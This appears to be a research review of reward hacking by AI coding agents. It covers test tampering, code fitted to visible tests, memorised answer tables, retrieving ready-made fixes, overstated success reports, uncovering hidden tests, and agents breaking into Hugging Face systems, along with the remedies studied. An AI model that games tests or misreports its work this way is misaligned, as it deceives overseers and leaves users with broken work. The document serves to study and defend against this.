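*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, describes training coding agents to fix bugs from public software projects. An automated review of one model's attempts recorded seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. One of these, "changing the tests", covers weakening checks, altering expected outputs and marking tests to be skipped.

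| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Changing the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Changing test settings or the test environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Fitting the code to the expected grading method | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Looking for the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
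| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Attempts in which the agent changed the tests passed less often than average. The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that its precautions had removed much of the benefit of changing them. But agents may change tests mainly when they are stuck, and those attempts would have passed less often anyway. Attempts in which the agent retrieved a ready-made solution passed more often, so a reward for passing could reinforce this behavior.

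*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports lower rates of reward hacking for a small agent that Microsoft researchers trained on about 1,500 synthetic tasks. Search rules flagged 546 of 2,499 attempts by the final version, and language-model judges confirmed 31 of those as reward hacking, or 1.2 percent of all attempts. Other passages in the paper give rates of 2.5 and 3.07 percent. Adding a skip marker to a test counts as reward hacking if the test already existed, but not if the agent wrote the test itself as an experiment.

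In most of the confirmed cases, the agent weakened a test that the grader uses, which has no effect because the grader restores its own copy of the test before running it. Kim and colleagues conclude that no attempt succeeded, although their appendix lists one as "confirmed effective". From the first to the last of five training rounds, the agent's score on a standard benchmark rose from 49.1 to 61.5 percent, while the rate of attempted hacking stayed at about 3 percent or less. Training on test results therefore doesn't always increase tampering, at least when tampering earns no reward.

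### Cheating rates on faulty tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating by altering tests to contradict the written task, so that no honest solution can pass. For example, if a function should return 4, the altered test might require 5. Agents had instructions to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that the agent had violated its instructions.

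GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76 percent of the altered tasks from real software projects but only 2.9 percent of the altered programming puzzles. Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 also wrote code that detected a test or returned different outputs for the same input.

These rates don't apply to ordinary work, in which most tests are sound. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, used nine problems with faulty tests or graders and nine with sound ones. Cheating was close to zero on the sound problems, but on the faulty ones it occurred in 23.6 percent of runs, averaged over eight models. That figure is probably high for models in general, because Gomez screened 14 models and dropped the six that cheated least.

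The evaluation organization METR has seen similar behaviour in its own tests of new models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that modified tests or scoring code to raise their scores. METR (2026) later detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, this estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

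Published rates of cheating vary widely with the task and the definition. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at one set of tasks. It also cites a review of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, which looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened monitoring and classed nearly 2 percent of sessions as severe. The UK's AI Security Institute found no clear relation between capability and cheating in an evaluation that covered many kinds of cheating besides test tampering, and suggests that training methods matter a great deal.

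### Passing the tests without delivering the work

An agent can also neglect the user's request without changing any tests. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, a set of components that other programs can reuse. They checked the result with 222 tests. Because a library has no screen, the tests ran on a small demonstration app that was supposed to use the library. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In twelve others, they could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but couldn't read the tests' code.

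Agents that weren't given the tests delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. When agents had the tests, eleven of the twelve runs passed 221 or 222. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161. But in seven of the eleven high-scoring runs, the demonstration app contained its own version of at least one of four main functions, such as sorting, and the library's version was unused or missing.

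Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one run, all 29 resizing tests still passed without the library's resizing code. In another run, where the app did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed. One agent, which reported that it had implemented the whole table, delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library.

They don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were sound and a correct library would have passed them all. It fits Krakovna and colleagues' broader definition of specification gaming if one treats the tests as the objective. But the written task explicitly required a library, so the agents also failed to follow an instruction. The study didn't train the agents on these tests, so it shows how already trained agents respond to a test signal but can't show what a reward taught them.

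*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' results on visible and hidden tests for 30 larger tasks, up to an entire operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden ones check combinations of the same features. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs instead of a compiler. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

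The memorized table is clearly gaming, but the gap that Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues use to measure reward hacking doesn't prove gaming on its own. A programmer who builds each feature correctly but can't get them to work together would produce the same gap. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which fits a lack of skill at least as well as it fits gaming.

### Effects of training on test results

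Most of these studies examine finished models, but a few follow models during training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could edit both their solutions to mathematical tasks and the tests that checked them. Models that could solve the tasks honestly switched to easy exploits during training. The Qwen Team saw a similar change in a training run without monitoring, where the pass rate stayed high but the share of attempts that passed without a shortcut fell sharply late in training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared several models on coding and other tasks and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raises the rate of specification gaming.

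How far the behaviour spreads is less clear. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, in which models trained on simple tasks that they could game went on to game more complex ones, and sometimes altered their own reward function. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examines the spread to misbehaviour outside coding, known as emergent misalignment. In its experiment, models trained on 103 programming problems with wrong tests and deliberate loopholes, while a control group trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed. The control matters because training on code might change a model even if it never learned to cheat. Some models had first trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. According to the paper, this did not protect them from emergent misalignment.

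In 2026, agents in an internal security evaluation at OpenAI also went far beyond editing tests when they were given tasks that were impossible as configured. According to Gomez, they looked for workarounds instead of reporting the faults, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Rogero's reading, they were apparently still trying to cheat on their assigned tests. If so, the incident is an extreme case of gaming tests and gives little evidence about whether such gaming makes a model behave badly for unrelated reasons.

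### Legitimate skips and test edits

Developers have good reasons to edit and skip tests. If a shop changes its rounding rule, someone has to update the payment test that checks the old rule. A team may also skip a test on an operating system that lacks the feature it checks, or skip a flaky test until someone fixes it. A study that counted every edit or skip as gaming would mislabel a lot of ordinary work.

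Kim and colleagues separate adapted tests from weakened ones by comparing each edit with a reference fix, a known correct solution that the agent doesn't see. If the reference fix would pass the agent's new check, the agent has adapted the test to the intended behaviour. If the new check accepts results that the reference fix would never produce, or no longer checks anything, the edit counts as weakening. In one case, an agent was right to change a test that expected an error, because the reference fix removed that error. About five judgments remained doubtful. In these, the agent's fix differed from the reference, and the new test was as strict as the old one but matched the agent's own result.

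Gomez uses a simpler rule that counts any change to the test files as reward hacking, even if the submitted solution is correct. The rule is easy to apply consistently, but the tests in these problems were faulty, so some of the 35 runs that edited them before any remedy was applied may have been attempts to repair them. The Qwen Team's category of changed tests includes updates to stored outputs. Developers routinely make such updates when a program's output is supposed to change, so the 3.7 percent may also include legitimate edits. Zhong and colleagues avoid the problem by forbidding all test edits.

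### Hidden and protected tests

Restoring the original tests before grading makes edits to them useless. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, read-only tests worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing the tests, and didn't reduce honest performance the way hiding the tests did. Read-only tests don't stop an agent from writing code that recognizes the visible tests. Protection also has to cover every relevant file. The FrogNano grader restores only the files that its own tests replace, so a weakened test elsewhere in the project would remain in place.

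Completely hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, fair tasks, presumably because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) shows agents most of the tests and withholds a random 30 percent, up to ten, without telling them. Code that only contains the answers to the visible tests should then fail the withheld ones. This works only if the withheld tests are sound. Gomez's nine faulty problems come from this benchmark, and some of their graders reject valid solutions.

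Agents may also discover hidden tests. According to Rogero, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol using intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the agents never read the tests but still built mainly what the tests covered. Hiding tests makes answers harder to copy, but it doesn't check requirements that no test covers.

### Reviewing an agent's changes

Another remedy is to have a person or a second model review what the agent did. Zhong and colleagues gave two Claude models the logs of agents that had cheated successfully. The reviewers recognized 86 to 89 percent of the cases on the programming puzzles, but only 42 to 65 percent on the larger projects. In one case they missed, the task was to stop using outdated names for two database settings, but the altered test required the value under an outdated name. The agent satisfied the test and justified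 this as "backward compatibility", and the reviewer accepted the explanation.

During training, the Qwen Team used a monitor to check each attempt for known shortcuts and penalized the attempts it caught. The table shows averages over three benchmarks.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
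| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The ordinary pass rate fell by nearly eight points, while the share of apparently honest passes rose by twenty points. A team that tracked only the pass rate would have concluded that the monitor was harmful.

The monitor's rules mainly cover looking up existing solutions, so these results are weaker evidence about test tampering. The same monitor determines both the penalty and the final count, so an agent that had learned to avoid detection would appear honest. To reduce this risk, the Qwen Team had a separate reviewer search for new shortcuts throughout training and added those it found to the rules.

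Reviewing every suspicious edit by hand would take a lot of work. With the FrogNano search rules, a reviewer would read about 18 flagged attempts for each confirmed case.

### Clearer instructions and a way to report problems

Instructions can greatly reduce cheating on simple tasks. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92 percent of cases under a loose prompt and 1 percent under a prompt that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On the larger projects, stricter wording reduced the rate only from 66 to 54 percent. Also letting the model end the task and call for a person cut the rate to 9 percent, though this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. General appeals are less reliable. In a METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80 percent of runs by default, 70 percent when asked not to "reward hack", and 95 percent when asked to use only methods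 the designer probably intended.

Gomez tested a written policy against cheating and a tool for reporting faulty tests, separately and together. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, applied the same measures to a different task. Agents had to set up a program so that its tests would pass, but the program needed a package they couldn't obtain. They could pass only by inventing a replacement or changing the tests. The table shows how often agents cheated.

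| Remedy | Gomez, eight models | Matter, Qwen3.5-Plus | Matter, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Policy | 9.7% | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Policy and reporting tool | 5.3% | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Both, plus a rule against invented replacements | not tested | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

In Gomez's study, the combination eliminated cheating for six of the eight models without a detectable loss in solved problems. The 19 runs that still cheated all came from the two Gemini models, and 15 of them had edited the tests. The policy was better at preventing memorized answers than test edits.

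Matter's results show that a general policy may do little when it doesn't name the behaviour in question. Developers often use stand-ins for missing packages in tests, so an agent might reasonably consider one acceptable unless a rule explicitly forbids it. But naming the behaviour wasn't always enough. In an earlier experiment with an existing setup tool, agents invented the package in 15 of 24 runs despite a direct ban. One agent quoted the ban, described its replacement as "providing the missing dependency", and then built it.

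The most effective version put the ban in the main prompt and ended the run as soon as the agent reported a problem. Neither model cheated in 16 runs. In another existing tool, agents under these rules still cheated in 13 of 16 runs. None cheated after Matter replaced the original prompt and removed a reminder to pass the tests that was repeated after every step. The samples are small and cover only two missing packages, but the result suggests that a ban can fail when the rest of the prompt keeps stressing the test result.

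### Selectors and coding agents compared

Test selectors and coding agents can both sometimes raise their scores by checking less, but for selectors this depends on the reward formula. If the reward penalizes test time, skipping every test can be the best policy. Under the RETECS reward for each failing test, however, running fewer tests can only lower the score. Coding agents are usually rewarded for passing tests, so a weaker test never lowers their score.

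A coding agent also has a wider range of actions than a test selector. A designer can calculate the reward for a selector's trivial policies, but nobody can list everything a coding agent might do to a project. The formula R(c, T) shows that tampering could increase the reward but not what form it will take, so the Qwen Team had to keep adding rules during training.

The damage is also harder to see when an agent weakens a test than when a selector skips one. If the payment test was skipped, the team can run it later to get the missing result, but a weakened payment test produces a pass that looks like any other and passes again when rerun, so the team needs the original test to find the fault.

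A selector such as RETECS has no input that represents what a test is for, so any gaming would come from the pattern of past rewards. Coding agents, in contrast, often write about the tests and the grader. One agent in the study by Ma and colleagues planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Matter cautions that such notes don't necessarily explain why an agent acted as it did. The difference still affects which remedies are possible, because a written rule can change what a coding agent does, but a selector like RETECS has no input for one.

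The evidence for gaming is much stronger for coding agents than for test selectors. Logs record the agents' edits directly, and in both the *Countdown-Code* experiment and the Qwen Team's unmonitored run, shortcuts replaced honest work during training. For selectors, most of the evidence comes from calculating what a reward favours. The closest experimental result is that the pairwise selector ranked failing tests late, which could be due to poor learning. The coding studies make it more plausible that a flawed test-based reward has practical effects, but they can't show that any particular selector has gamed its reward.

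Using a coding agent together with learned test selection could hide a fault for longer. If the agent weakens the payment test so that it passes every time, a selector that favours recent failures will run it less and less often. Restoring the original test would not reveal the fault quickly, because the selector would still give the test a low priority. This follows from how the two systems work, but none of these studies tested them together.
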